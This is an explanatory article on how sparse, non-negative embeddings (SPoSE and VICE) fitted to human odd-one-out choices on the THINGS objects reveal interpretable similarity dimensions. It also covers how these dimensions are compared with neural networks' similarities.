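# Interpretable dimensions of object similarity in humans and neural networks

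## Odd-one-out choices and similarity as a sum of shared properties

Research on the dimensions of object similarity tries to explain why people find some objects more alike than others, using a few dozen properties that a person can name, such as being an animal, being metallic or being red. Researchers can run the same analysis on an artificial neural network to learn what its similarities are based on and how closely they match human ones. To collect the human evidence, researchers show someone pictures of three objects, such as a tomato, milk and a table, and ask which is least similar to the other two. The person will probably pick the table, because tomato and milk are both food. If wine replaces the table, the person may pick the tomato, since milk and wine belong to a narrower kind of food. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues,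 2019) gives this example and adds that, when shown with a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could pair with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both make good projectiles. The property that decides the choice therefore depends on which other objects are shown with the tomato.

### The task and the objects

Psychologists call this the triplet odd-one-out task. Picking the odd one out of three objects is the same as picking the most similar pair. Zheng and colleagues treat the third object as a stand-in for the many situations in which a person might meet the other two. With enough different third objects, the share of trials in which people keep a pair together measures the pair's general similarity. Participants never have to put a property into words. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) stresses this advantage, because no single verbal description would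 suit every comparison among so many kinds of object.

The objects come from THINGS, a database that Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built to sample the nameable objects of American English systematically. They started with about 40,000 words that people had rated for concreteness and kept the 8,671 nouns rated at least 4 out of 5. They then removed by hand words that didn't suit a picture of a single object, such as places one can walk through, people in roles such as "doctor", extinct or imaginary creatures, and things that always carry text, such as newspapers. This left 3,397 words, which became 3,228 concepts after they merged synonyms and split words with two meanings, such as "bat". Online workers then tried to name a photograph of each concept. The researchers removed another 1,374 concepts at this stage, about half of them because people used a broader word, such as "bird"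 for a blue jay. The final database has 1,854 object concepts and 26,107 photographs, with at least twelve for each concept.

These decisions limit what later analyses can find, since a property can only emerge from the choices if several objects in the set share it. The similarity task also used one photograph per concept, without a caption, so whether redness counts for an object whose colour varies depends partly on which photograph was used.

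Zheng and colleagues used 1,450,119 choices by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released the full collection, 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They had discarded almost 15 per cent of the responses, from workers who answered too fast, answered too repetitively or gave several different ages. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the collection covers less than half of one per cent of them. Each pair of objects appears about eight times on average, which is far too few to measure the pair's similarity directly, so any complete account must also use people's choices about other objects.

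Participants were told to focus on the object, but not what should make one the odd one out. The choice of task matters because much of the later argument depends on how far people rely on meaning and how far on appearance. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight similarity tasks, with 100 online participants in each. For natural photographs, tasks that measured response times mostly captured visual features, sorting tasks mostly captured semantic ones, and choice tasks, including the odd-one-out task, captured both. The odd-one-out task therefore does not force a preference for meaning in the human data, though a different task would have shifted the balance. Instructions can also shift it. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups judged triplets of the same 190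 concepts by their visible properties, by their function, or by where one would expect to find them.

### How far people agree

People who see the same triplet often disagree, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. Suppose 25 people see one triplet and 17 of them choose the same object as the odd one out. The best possible prediction is the majority answer, which is right 68 per cent of the time. The average of this figure over many triplets is the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy possible for any model that does not know who is answering. Random guessing is right 33 per cent of the time.

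To estimate the ceiling, Zheng and colleagues gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. After quality checks, 614 triplets still had at least 20 answers, and these gave a ceiling of 67.3 per cent. Hebart and colleagues repeated the estimate with new triplets as the collection grew and again got about 68 per cent. They note that the method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because it takes the majority answer from the same sample that it then scores. A model that is right on 60 per cent of trials is therefore more than three quarters of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

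People's choices may disagree because of carelessness or because of real differences between them. When Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplet twice, the ceiling rose to about 86 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials after the original and some people may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap between 68 and 86 per cent suggests that a good part of the disagreement reflects stable differences in what individuals find similar. Models fitted to the pooled choices describe a kind of average person and cannot capture those differences.

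### Similarity as a sum

The guiding idea of the analysis is that two objects are similar to the degree that they share properties. Each object gets a list of numbers, one for every property. The table that holds all the lists is an embedding; each column is a dimension, and each single number, called a loading, gives the strength with which an object has that dimension. Zheng and colleagues define the similarity of objects *i* and *j* as

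$$S_{ij} = \sum_{f=1}^{p} x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

where $x_{if}$ is the loading of object *i* on dimension *f*, and *p* is the number of dimensions. Since each term is a product, a property adds to the similarity of two objects only if both of them have it. Invented loadings for the opening example make the arithmetic plain:

| Object | Food | Drink | Red | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
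| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tomato and milk have a similarity of 1, all of it from the food column. In a triplet with the table, they are the most similar pair, because the table shares nothing with either of them. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 2 (food and drink), and tomato and wine have a similarity of 1.5 (food and some redness). Tomato and milk are now the least similar pair, and the tomato is the likely odd one out because milk and wine are the most similar.

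In this model, the similarity of tomato and milk is the same in both triplets. A third object can only add rival pairs; it cannot make people attend more to one property of the tomato and less to another. Experiments indicate that real judgements don't always work this way. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found reliable cycles, in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and yet more similar to C than to A. No fixed set of similarities can produce that pattern. They also found that a dimension can become more or less prominent depending on which objects are shown. The sum of products is therefore an approximation that leaves out part of the effect of context that the task was meant to sample. How good the approximation is depends on how close it comes to the noise ceiling.

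Two restrictions on the loadings make the columns readable. The first is that no loading may be negative. If negative loadings were allowed, a car and a chair that both scored −1 on an animal dimension would gain a full point of similarity for not being animals, and a negative product on one dimension could cancel a positive one on another. Readers could then no longer tell what a column contributes without studying all the others. With non-negative loadings, properties can only add to similarity. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) write in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* that dimensions "cannot cancel each other out". The drawback is that anything cars and chairs have in common, such as being man-made, needs its own column.

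The second restriction is sparsity, meaning that most loadings should be zero or close to it. Any one object has only a few of the properties that matter across all objects. A tomato is food and is red, but it is not a vehicle, a garment or a musical instrument. People also list only a handful of features when asked to describe things. Riesenhuber adds that, according to theories of neural coding, the brain represents a stimulus with a small subset of active neurons. The researchers build the restrictions into their fitting methods, SPoSE and its Bayesian successor VICE, as assumptions, partly because they are plausible and partly because they give columns that people can interpret. The arguments for these assumptions do not prove that the mind stores objects as short lists of positive numbers.

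Loadings have no upper limit, so a large one can mean that an object has a property to a high degree or that the property carries a lot of weight when people choose. The model does not separate the two. Zheng and colleagues describe how the weights affect choices. If two objects belong to one category and the third does not, the choice usually depends on the number of shared properties. Three animals share most of their properties, so the choice depends on how strongly each animal has them. When all three objects come from different categories, people may choose based on something as slight as two pictures both being very red.

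### Feature lists, expert ratings and scaling

Earlier researchers mostly obtained object properties by asking people to list them. Zheng and colleagues review the main efforts. In 2005, McRae and colleagues had hundreds of participants name the properties of 541 objects, which gave 2,526 features. For example, a hammer "is a tool", is heavy, and is for hammering nails. Devereux and colleagues extended this in 2014 to 638 objects and 5,929 features. Such lists are easy to read, and they remain useful for checking what a dimension means. But they record only whether an object has a feature, not to what degree. Some features are so specific that they apply to hardly anything. People also leave out many features that apply to nearly everything, as well as those that don't occur to them without a context. For example, few people asked to describe a tomato would mention that it can be thrown.

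In 2016, Binder and colleagues instead chose 65 features in advance, covering kinds of information that evidence suggested the brain represents (sensory, motor, spatial, emotional, social and so on), and asked people how strongly each applied to a concept. These ratings capture the differences of degree that feature lists miss, but they can cover only the features experts thought of, and some features are hard to rate. Neither lists nor ratings show which features people use when they judge how similar two things are. For example, a person may know that a tomato has seeds but never group objects by whether they have seeds.

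Multidimensional scaling works directly from similarity judgements, without a list of features or experts. It places objects as points in a space with few dimensions, so that similar objects lie close together. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces its use in cognitive science back to Roger Shepard's work of the 1960s. The resulting map is useful, but rotating it leaves the distances between points unchanged, so nothing in the standard method ties an axis to a property. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) notes that beyond the first few dimensions the axes are often hard to interpret. Non-negativity removes much of the freedom to rotate the axes, because most rotations of a sparse, non-negative table would make some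 of its entries negative.

### What one score of agreement leaves out

All these methods deal with the similarities of one person or group at a time. To compare two systems, researchers usually begin with a similarity matrix for each. This is a table with a row and a column for every object, and each cell holds the similarity of one pair. For 48 of the THINGS objects, Zheng and colleagues collected answers to all 17,296 possible triplets and filled each cell with the proportion of trials in which people kept that pair together. Researchers can compute a matrix of the same form from patterns of brain activity or from the activations inside a neural network. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, then correlates the cells of one matrix with the matching cells of the other. The method is popular because it can compare a brain scan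 with a neural network even though the two have no units of measurement in common.

Mahner and colleagues compared people with VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the two similarity matrices. The matrices therefore share about 30 per cent of their variance, but this single number does not show where they match. The network's similarities might match people's for animals and food but miss what tools have in common, or they might match a little for everything. The network could also reach the right similarities for the wrong reasons, for example by grouping strawberries with cherries by colour when people group them as fruit.

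The sum of products explains why the number is so uninformative. Each cell in a matrix adds up contributions from all the dimensions, so its value doesn't show how much each one contributed. Mahner and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that knowing a dog is more similar to a cow than to a car doesn't reveal whether the reason is that dogs and cows are both alive, that they are both natural, or that they are alike in size, shape or some way nobody has considered. Different measures of agreement also don't always move together. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) cites earlier findings that networks trained on more data make somewhat more human-like errors but don't necessarily fit brain recordings better.

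A researcher with a particular property in mind can build a matrix in which, for example, all animals are similar to each other and to nothing else, and correlate it with the observed matrix. This can't reveal a property that nobody guessed, and it compares one property with a matrix that mixes it with all the rest. To measure how much this mixing hinders detection, the researchers in the 2026 paper built similarity matrices from known dimensions, added noise, and tried to detect each dimension either by correlating it with the whole matrix or by first splitting the matrix into non-negative dimensions. Splitting first detected the dimensions at considerably higher levels of noise, and the advantage was greatest for those that contributed little to the overall similarity. The simulations favored this method, since the matrices really were sums of the kind it assumes and the researchers supplied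 the correct number of dimensions. With human choices, nobody knows that number beforehand, and the loadings have to be estimated from a few million noisy answers about which of three things does not belong.

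## Fitting sparse non-negative dimensions to odd-one-out choices

SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) estimates all the loadings together, searching for the table of loadings that makes people's choices as probable as possible while keeping most loadings at or near zero. This requires a rule that turns the loadings of three objects into a probability for each possible answer, and a score for how well a whole table accounts for all the answers. VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), which followed three years later, uses the same rule but a different score.

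### From loadings to choice probabilities

Three objects make three pairs, and the sum of products gives each pair a similarity. If people always kept the most similar pair together, these three numbers would settle every trial. But people who see the same triplet often disagree, so Zheng and colleagues treat the answer as partly random. They make the probability of keeping a pair together proportional to the exponential of its similarity:

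$$p(i,j \mid i,j,k) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

This formula is the softmax function. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the three probabilities add up to one. Only the differences between the similarities affect the probabilities. A pair whose similarity is 1 higher than another pair's is 2.7 times as likely to stay together, and a pair whose similarity is 3 higher is 20 times as likely.

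Here is an invented example with three dimensions:

| Object | Animal | Metallic | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Beetle | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Coin | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Lion and beetle share only the animal dimension, which gives 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92. Beetle and coin share a little metallic shine (0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15) and some roundness (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60), which add up to 0.75. Lion and coin share no dimensions, which gives 0.

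| Pair kept together | Similarity | Exponential | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion and beetle | 1.92 | 6.82 | 0.69 | Coin |
| Beetle and coin | 0.75 | 2.12 | 0.21 | Lion |
| Lion and coin | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Beetle |

The model predicts that just over two-thirds of people will pick the coin. It predicts that even the lion and the coin will be paired in one answer out of ten. That tenth has to cover both lapses of attention and any reasons for pairing them that the three columns leave out.

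The overall size of the loadings also affects the predicted probabilities. Doubling every number in the table would quadruple the similarities and raise the coin's probability from 0.69 to 0.99, although the coin was already the most likely answer. Zheng and colleagues set no upper limit on the loadings partly to allow probabilities this high, because people group some pairs together almost regardless of the third object.

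The researchers considered adapting older models of similarity judgement before writing their own. One doesn't produce choice probabilities, and another, from Tamuz and colleagues in 2011, would have required tuning an extra constant. They also tried replacing the dot product of two objects' loadings with the straight-line distance between them, which predicted choices slightly less well.

### Scoring a whole table of loadings

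The score for a single answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes raise the score most. In the example, picking the coin adds 0.38 to the score, picking the lion adds 1.55 and picking the beetle adds 2.30. With a model that always gave each object a one-in-three chance, every answer would add 1.10.

SPoSE adds up these amounts over all the training trials and then adds a penalty for the size of the loadings. It looks for the table *X* that makes the total as small as possible:

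$$\min_{X \ge 0}\; -\sum_{s=1}^{n} \ln p(a_s, b_s \mid i_s, j_s, k_s) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{f=1}^{p} x_{if}$$

In trial *s* the participant saw objects $i_s$, $j_s$ and $k_s$ and kept $a_s$ and $b_s$ together. There are *n* trials, *m* objects and *p* dimensions, and the researchers choose the constant λ. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the objective in this form. The 2019 paper describes minimising the total but omits the minus sign from the first term. Minimising that version would produce the table that predicts people's choices worst.

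The second term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the loadings. Since no loading can be negative here, this is just their sum. Each extra unit of loading adds λ to the objective, whichever object and dimension it belongs to. A loading therefore stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh this penalty. Most loadings, such as that of a lion on a metal dimension, don't, so they end up at or near zero.

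The fit starts from random numbers and improves them in small steps using Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm. Suppose a participant picks the coin in the example. Raising the lion's animal loading from 1.6 to 1.7 would raise the probability of that answer from 0.69 to 0.71, so the algorithm increases the loading a little. If the participant picks the lion instead, the algorithm decreases it. In the first dataset, each object took part in about 2,100 training trials, and its loadings settle where the effects of all these trials and the penalty cancel out. Many different tables can meet this condition, so the algorithm may stop at one that is better than similar tables but not the best overall, and another random start may lead to a somewhat different table.

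The penalty also determines how many columns remain. Suppose two identical columns each give two objects a loading of 1. Together they add 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the objects' similarity. A single column with loadings of √2, or about 1.41, also adds 2. Merging the columns therefore leaves the predictions unchanged but lowers the penalty, because each object's loadings now sum to about 1.41 instead of 2. Zheng and colleagues show that the same holds approximately for very similar columns. A penalty on the squares of the loadings would not have this effect, because 1² + 1² equals (√2)².

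Researchers can start with more dimensions than they expect to need, because the fit shrinks the surplus ones towards zero. But the fit may also merge two properties that people distinguish, if nearly the same objects have both. Zheng and colleagues accept this because the data might not separate such properties anyway, and one merged dimension may be easier to interpret than two that look redundant.

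### The first fit

For the first fit, the researchers used 90 per cent of their 1,450,119 choices to estimate the loadings and set aside the rest to choose λ. They tried 16 values between 0.0070 and 0.0100, and the fit with λ = 0.008 best predicted the reserved choices. That number means little by itself, because it depends on whether a program sums or averages the two terms. Muttenthaler and colleagues list 5.75 for their own SPoSE fits, evidently on another scale.

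The model started with 90 dimensions. After 1,000 passes through the data, many of them had shrunk to an average loading below 0.02. The researchers discarded these and kept 49. The remaining dimension with the highest average loading averaged 0.64, with a maximum of 2.3. Half of the objects had non-zero loadings on 14 dimensions or fewer, and no object had more than 29, so the loadings were about as sparse as the underlying theory assumes.

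Zheng and colleagues tested the model on the separately collected triplets that also gave the noise ceiling. The model's most likely answer matched people's choices 63.7 per cent of the time, against a ceiling of 67.3 per cent, so it covered 89 per cent of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. Any effects of context that the sum of products misses therefore lower accuracy by at most a few percentage points on randomly drawn triplets.

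For comparison, the researchers made the same predictions from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meanings, based on which words occur together in large bodies of text. Synset vectors have a separate list for each sense of a word, so a computer file and a nail file have different vectors. NNSE vectors are sparse and non-negative, like SPoSE's loadings. The table gives the share of correct predictions on the general test and on a harder one with 48 objects.

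| Source of the object's numbers | Numbers per object | General test | 48-object test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE | 49 | 0.637 | 0.592 |
| Synset | 50 | 0.486 | 0.400 |
| Synset | 300 | 0.493 | 0.425 |
| NNSE | 50 | 0.397 | 0.331 |
| NNSE | 2,500 | 0.491 | 0.412 |

The best word vectors cover a little less than half of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. The NNSE figures on the general test are rough because its vocabulary includes only 1,097 of the 1,854 objects, which left 129 triplets to score. The comparison is also uneven, since SPoSE was trained on more than a million choices from this task and the word vectors on none. Text statistics may contain much of the same information, but without the weights people give it when they compare pictures. NNSE's low scores show that sparsity and non-negativity are not enough to predict people's choices.

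The 48-object test checks whether the model can compare objects that it has never seen together. The researchers took one object from each of 48 common categories, removed every training triplet that contained any two of them, and fitted the model again. It could then compare a hammer and a tuba only through what it had learned about each from other objects. These triplets are also hard because no two of the objects belong to similar categories, so the choice depends on slight resemblances. Accuracy fell to 59.2 per cent. But the full similarity matrix of the 48 objects, computed from the model's probabilities, correlated at 0.90 with the matrix from people's choices, compared with 0.39 for the best word vectors. Each similarity in the matrix is averaged over many third objects, which removes much of the noise in single answers, and the matrix matters more than any one trial for later comparisons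 between people and networks.

### A spread for every loading

VICE addresses several weaknesses of SPoSE. SPoSE gives a single value for each loading, without indicating how precisely the choices determine it. Users must set their own threshold for discarding small dimensions. Because the L1 penalty increases at the same rate for small and large loadings, it also shrinks large loadings that the data support well.

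In Bayesian terms, the L1 penalty is a prior, which specifies how probable different loadings are before any data are observed. This prior is an exponential distribution, so the larger a loading is, the less probable it is. SPoSE finds the single most probable table of loadings under that prior. VICE instead uses a spike-and-slab prior and estimates a range of plausible values for each loading.

A spike-and-slab prior mixes two bell curves, both centred on zero:

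$$p(x) = \pi\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, 0,\, \sigma_{\text{spike}}^2) + (1-\pi)\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, 0,\, \sigma_{\text{slab}}^2)$$

The narrow curve, the spike, represents objects that lack the property, and the wide curve, the slab, represents objects that have it to some degree. The constant π is the share of loadings that come from the spike. In the example settings that Muttenthaler and colleagues publish with their code, the standard deviation is 0.25 for the spike and 1.0 for the slab, and π is 0.6. With these values, the probability that a loading comes from the spike is 86 per cent for a loading of exactly zero, 48 per cent for a loading of 0.5, and almost zero for a loading of 1.

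The mixture changes how much the penalty grows when a loading increases. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior, as it implicitly is in SPoSE, moving a loading from 0 to 0.5 adds 1.42 with the example settings, while moving it from 1 to 1.5 adds only 0.63. Under the L1 penalty, both moves add the same amount. VICE's prior therefore pulls weak loadings toward zero more strongly than moderate ones, although the pull strengthens again for loadings above about 2.

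VICE then describes each loading by a mean μ and a spread σ, the centre and standard deviation of a bell curve of plausible values. Calculating the exact probabilities for tens of thousands of loadings at once is not feasible. VICE uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match among simpler distributions, in this case those in which every loading varies independently of the rest. Writing *q* for this simpler distribution and *p(X)* for the prior, it minimises

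$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim q}\left[\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\ln q(X) - \ln p(X)\bigr) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \ln p(a_s, b_s \mid i_s, j_s, k_s)\right]$$

The last term is the score SPoSE uses for people's answers, averaged over trials. The rest measures how far the fitted distribution has moved from the prior.

At each step, the program draws a value for every loading by adding random noise with spread σ to the mean μ, sets any negative result to zero, and checks how well the resulting table predicts the choices. If random changes to the lion's animal loading make many predictions wrong, the fit makes that loading's spread small. If the changes make no difference, the loading's mean and spread stay close to what the prior implies. The spread therefore measures how tightly the choices determine a loading. It probably understates the uncertainty, because VICE treats the loadings as independent, although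 one can often rise while another falls without affecting the predictions. It also covers only the region around one solution, and a new random start may lead to another.

VICE uses the spreads to decide which dimensions to discard. An object counts towards a dimension if its loading has at least a 95 per cent probability of being above zero, so the mean must be at least 1.64 times the spread. A mean of 0.5 qualifies with a spread of 0.2 but not with a spread of 0.5. VICE removes every dimension with five or fewer qualifying objects. The recommended threshold in the code's instructions is either five or ten.

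VICE's rule and SPoSE's small-average criterion can disagree. If only 20 of the 1,854 objects had a certain property, each with a loading of 1.5, the average loading on that dimension would be 0.016. The dimension would look negligible by SPoSE's criterion, but VICE would keep it as long as at least six of the loadings were reliable. VICE would also keep a dimension with ten tiny but reliable loadings, even if it hardly affected any choice. Its rule tests only whether a dimension is reliably present, so the dimension's effect on choices has to be checked separately.

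SPoSE ran for a fixed 1,000 passes through the data. VICE stops when the number of dimensions kept under the rule has not changed for 500 passes, though researchers adjust this stopping criterion in practice. Mahner and colleagues fitted VICE to human and VGG-16 choices to compare the two. They started with 150 dimensions and stopped after 500 stable passes or 1,000 in all, whichever came first.

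With all the training data, these changes made almost no difference to accuracy. VICE matched 63.8 per cent of the test choices and SPoSE 63.7 per cent. One reason is that the ceiling left little room for improvement. Another is that the objective divides the term involving the prior by the number of trials, so with 1.3 million trials the shape of the prior hardly matters.

The prior matters more when there is little data. Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the fits on subsets of the data, and VICE predicted better than SPoSE with 5 or 10 per cent of the choices. Five per cent is about 65,000 choices, fewer than the 91,000 or so loadings in a table of 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions. Much of the table therefore depends on the method's assumptions, and VICE's evidently suit the data better. On the full dataset, VICE's advantage is more in agreement between repeated runs than in accuracy.

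### How many choices are enough

To help researchers plan how many choices to collect, Muttenthaler and colleagues derive a number that is guaranteed to suffice. They first round every loading to one of *k* + 1 evenly spaced values. With *k* = 4 and steps of one half, the possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. In the lion example, rounding lowers the coin's probability from 0.69 to 0.63, but the coin remains the most likely answer.

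Rounding makes the number of possible tables finite. With *m* objects and *p* dimensions there are $(k+1)^{mp}$ of them. For any one table fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk that a sample of *n* trials is misleading. The chance that the table's error rate in the sample is lower than its true error rate by more than ε is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But the fitting method picks its table after seeing the trials, and it might pick just the one that the sample flatters. To be safe, the researchers add up this chance over all the possible tables and require the total to stay below a small number δ. Solving for *n* gives

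$$n \ge \frac{m\,p\,\ln(k+1) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,854 objects and 50 dimensions, there are 92,700 loadings. The researchers set *k* = 4, a tolerance ε of 0.1 (ten percentage points of accuracy) and a δ of 0.001. The formula then gives 50 × (92,700 × 1.609 + 6.9), or about 7.5 million triplets. The loadings term accounts for nearly all of this total. Reducing δ to one in a million would add only about 350 triplets, while halving the tolerance to five points would quadruple the total to 30 million. The largest loading that VICE found for the THINGS objects is 2.63, above the maximum of 2 that these settings allow. Allowing values up to 3, with *k* = 6, raises the requirement to about 9.0 million triplets.

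The first dataset had only 1.3 million training triplets, for which the smallest tolerance the formula can guarantee is 0.24. A model that was right on 65 per cent of its training triplets would therefore be guaranteed only 41 per cent on new ones, not much above chance. Both methods actually came within four percentage points of the noise ceiling on new triplets.

These facts are compatible because the formula gives a sufficient number of choices, not a necessary one. With fewer than 7.5 million choices, the guarantee no longer holds, but the model may still predict well. The number is so high because the argument covers every possible table, including those in which all 92,700 loadings are unrelated to one another. The loadings of real objects are far more orderly. If every object had exactly 14 non-zero loadings out of 50, close to the median in the first fit, far fewer tables would be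 possible and the same reasoning would require about 4.4 million choices. Accounting for the similar loadings of related objects, such as dogs, cats and horses, would lower the number further.

Recent theory shows how much such assumptions can reduce the number of triplets needed in a related task, in which a participant sees a reference object and says which of two others is closer to it. In 2024 Alon and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, this number grows with the number of objects times the number of dimensions, as in the formula above. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, prove that the number of dimensions no longer matters if the farther object is always more than 1 + α times as far from the reference as the nearer one. The number of triplets needed then grows only with *n*/α², where *n* is now the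 number of objects. Their proof places all the objects along a randomly chosen line. Under the same condition, the objects' positions on that line are enough to get slightly more than half of the answers right, however many dimensions the objects originally had. People's odd-one-out choices are noisy and often close, so this result can't tell us how many triplets THINGS needs, but it does show that counting loadings can greatly overstate the number required.

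*Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) recommends starting with *d n* log *n* triplets, or twice as many, for *n* objects in *d* dimensions, and collecting more if the error is still falling. For 1,854 objects and 50 dimensions, this is 0.7 to 1.4 million triplets, using natural logarithms. The advice is for methods that place objects by distance, without non-negative loadings, but the upper figure is close to the size of the first SPoSE dataset.

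Hebart and colleagues later refitted SPoSE with 4.1 million training choices, about three times as many as before. Accuracy did not rise (64.1 per cent, compared with 64.6 per cent for the earlier model in the same evaluation), but the number of dimensions grew from 49 to 66. Some dimensions had split in two, such as one that had combined plants with the colour green, and others had become more specific, such as one for desserts in addition to the one for food. The new model also did better on seven of eight existing sets of similarity ratings for objects within one category, such as animals or vehicles. Random triplets seldom contain three animals or three vehicles, so these improvements barely affect overall accuracy. About 1.5 million choices were enough to predict a typical trial, while finer distinctions needed several million.

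### Choosing between the two methods

Neither method is clearly more accurate on large datasets, and researchers continue to use both. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues, 2025) used SPoSE to model 1.87 million choices about 600 photographs of materials such as wool, brass and oil. Participants saw a reference picture and said which of two others was more similar to it, so the model compared two pairs and guessing would be right half the time. The fit started from 90 dimensions, with λ at 0.0038, and kept 36. It predicted 71.9 per cent of choices against a ceiling of 73.8 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. For 1,200 triplets with 60 answers each, the model's probabilities also correlated at 0.81 with the proportions of people who gave each answer, so the softmax rule captures much of how divided people are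 as well as which answer most of them choose.

*Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* applied SPoSE to 1.25 million choices about short videos. The paper justifies using SPoSE by citing its past success and the ability to compare the results with earlier ones. Comparability is a sound reason when the earlier dimensions also came from SPoSE, because the effect of changing methods could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between objects and actions.

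VICE is the better choice when data are scarce. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* used it with only 1,218 triplets, each with four answers, and obtained nine dimensions that predicted 76.9 per cent of the test choices, where guessing would score 50 per cent. For 17 per cent of the triplets the four answers had split evenly, so no model could have come near 100 per cent. With a dataset this small, the overall pattern of similarity is more reliable than the exact number of dimensions. The five best combinations of settings gave between five and nine dimensions, yet the similarity matrices of the other four correlated at 0.92 on average with that of the best.

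VICE is also useful for estimating how uncertain people are about their choices. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* used human choices to adjust the representations of vision networks. A single choice doesn't show whether the decision was easy or close, so the researchers fitted VICE to the THINGS choices and used it to estimate people's uncertainty about each triplet. SPoSE also produces choice probabilities, but it computes them from one fixed table of loadings and doesn't account for uncertainty in the loadings themselves.

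VICE estimates two numbers for every loading, and its prior has three constants to set, whereas SPoSE has only λ. Muttenthaler and colleagues supply a program that compares combinations of these constants. Researchers who have only a table of pairwise similarities can't use either method directly, but they can factorise the table. Mahner and colleagues found in 2026 that this worked about as well on the THINGS choices with 35 dimensions. For a new study with a few thousand or tens of thousands of choices, VICE is the natural starting point. For one with millions, SPoSE is adequate if the main aim is to predict choices or compare the results with older SPoSE dimensions, but VICE is worth the additional tuning if the conclusions depend on which loadings are reliably above zero.

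## The dimensions found in human choices

The columns of a table fitted with SPoSE or VICE come without names, so researchers interpret each column by looking at the objects with the highest loadings and asking people what these objects have in common. Two sets of columns from the THINGS choices now have names. Hebart, Zheng, Pereira and Baker published the first in 2020. It has 49 dimensions, like the 2019 fit, and comes from nearly the same choices. Hebart and colleagues published the second, with 66 dimensions, in 2023.

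### Kinds of thing, uses, materials and appearance

The columns describe very different kinds of properties. In the 2019 fit, Zheng and colleagues found columns for animals, food, clothes, furniture, metal, wood and redness. The 2020 set also has dimensions for transportation, technology and body parts. *From fluffy to valuable*, a 2020 news item from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences (MPI CBS), takes its title from two more of these dimensions.

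Most of the 49 dimensions have a close counterpart among the 66. E, Du and colleagues (2026) name all 66 in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions*. The table groups most of them, with shortened names.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Kinds of thing | animals, plants, food, desserts, drinks and other fluids, people and bodies, body parts, heads, furnishings, transport, electronics, weapons |
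| Uses | sport and play, music and hobbies, construction and crafts, sitting or lying, walking, seeing, measuring, medicine, containers |
| Settings | outdoors, water, sky, household, bathroom, farm, winter |
| Materials and textures | metal, textile, wood, paper, string, grainy, fluffy |
| Shapes | round, spherical, elliptical, tubular, stick-shaped, long or thin, flat, pointed |
| Colours | white, black, red, orange, yellow, green, sand-coloured |
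| Patterns | fine-grained, coarse, grid-like, repetitive, beams or mesh |
| Evaluations and associations | valuable, disgusting, cute, stereotypically feminine, stereotypically masculine |

The groups overlap. A weapon is both a kind of object and something with a use, and a container has a typical shape as well as a purpose. Brown appears only together with wood, and there is no dimension for blue. No dimension stands for size alone either, although psychologists have long proposed real-world size as a basic dimension of objects. People know that a bus is bigger than a thimble, but they may seldom group objects by size when each one appears in its own photograph.

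Many of the full names join two properties, as in "wood-related or brown", "metallic or artificial", "paper-related or flat" and "tools or elongated". Most wooden objects are brown and many tools are long, so SPoSE tends to merge the properties in each pair, as it did at first with plants and the colour green.

Some of the joined names may instead reflect how hard it is to describe a column in words. In *Distributed representations of behaviorally-relevant object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2023) call one of the 66 dimensions "bug-related / non-mammalian / disgusting". The closest entry in the list from E and colleagues is "disgusting or slimy". If both names refer to the same column, as seems likely, someone who knew only the second would not guess that the column is largely about small animals.

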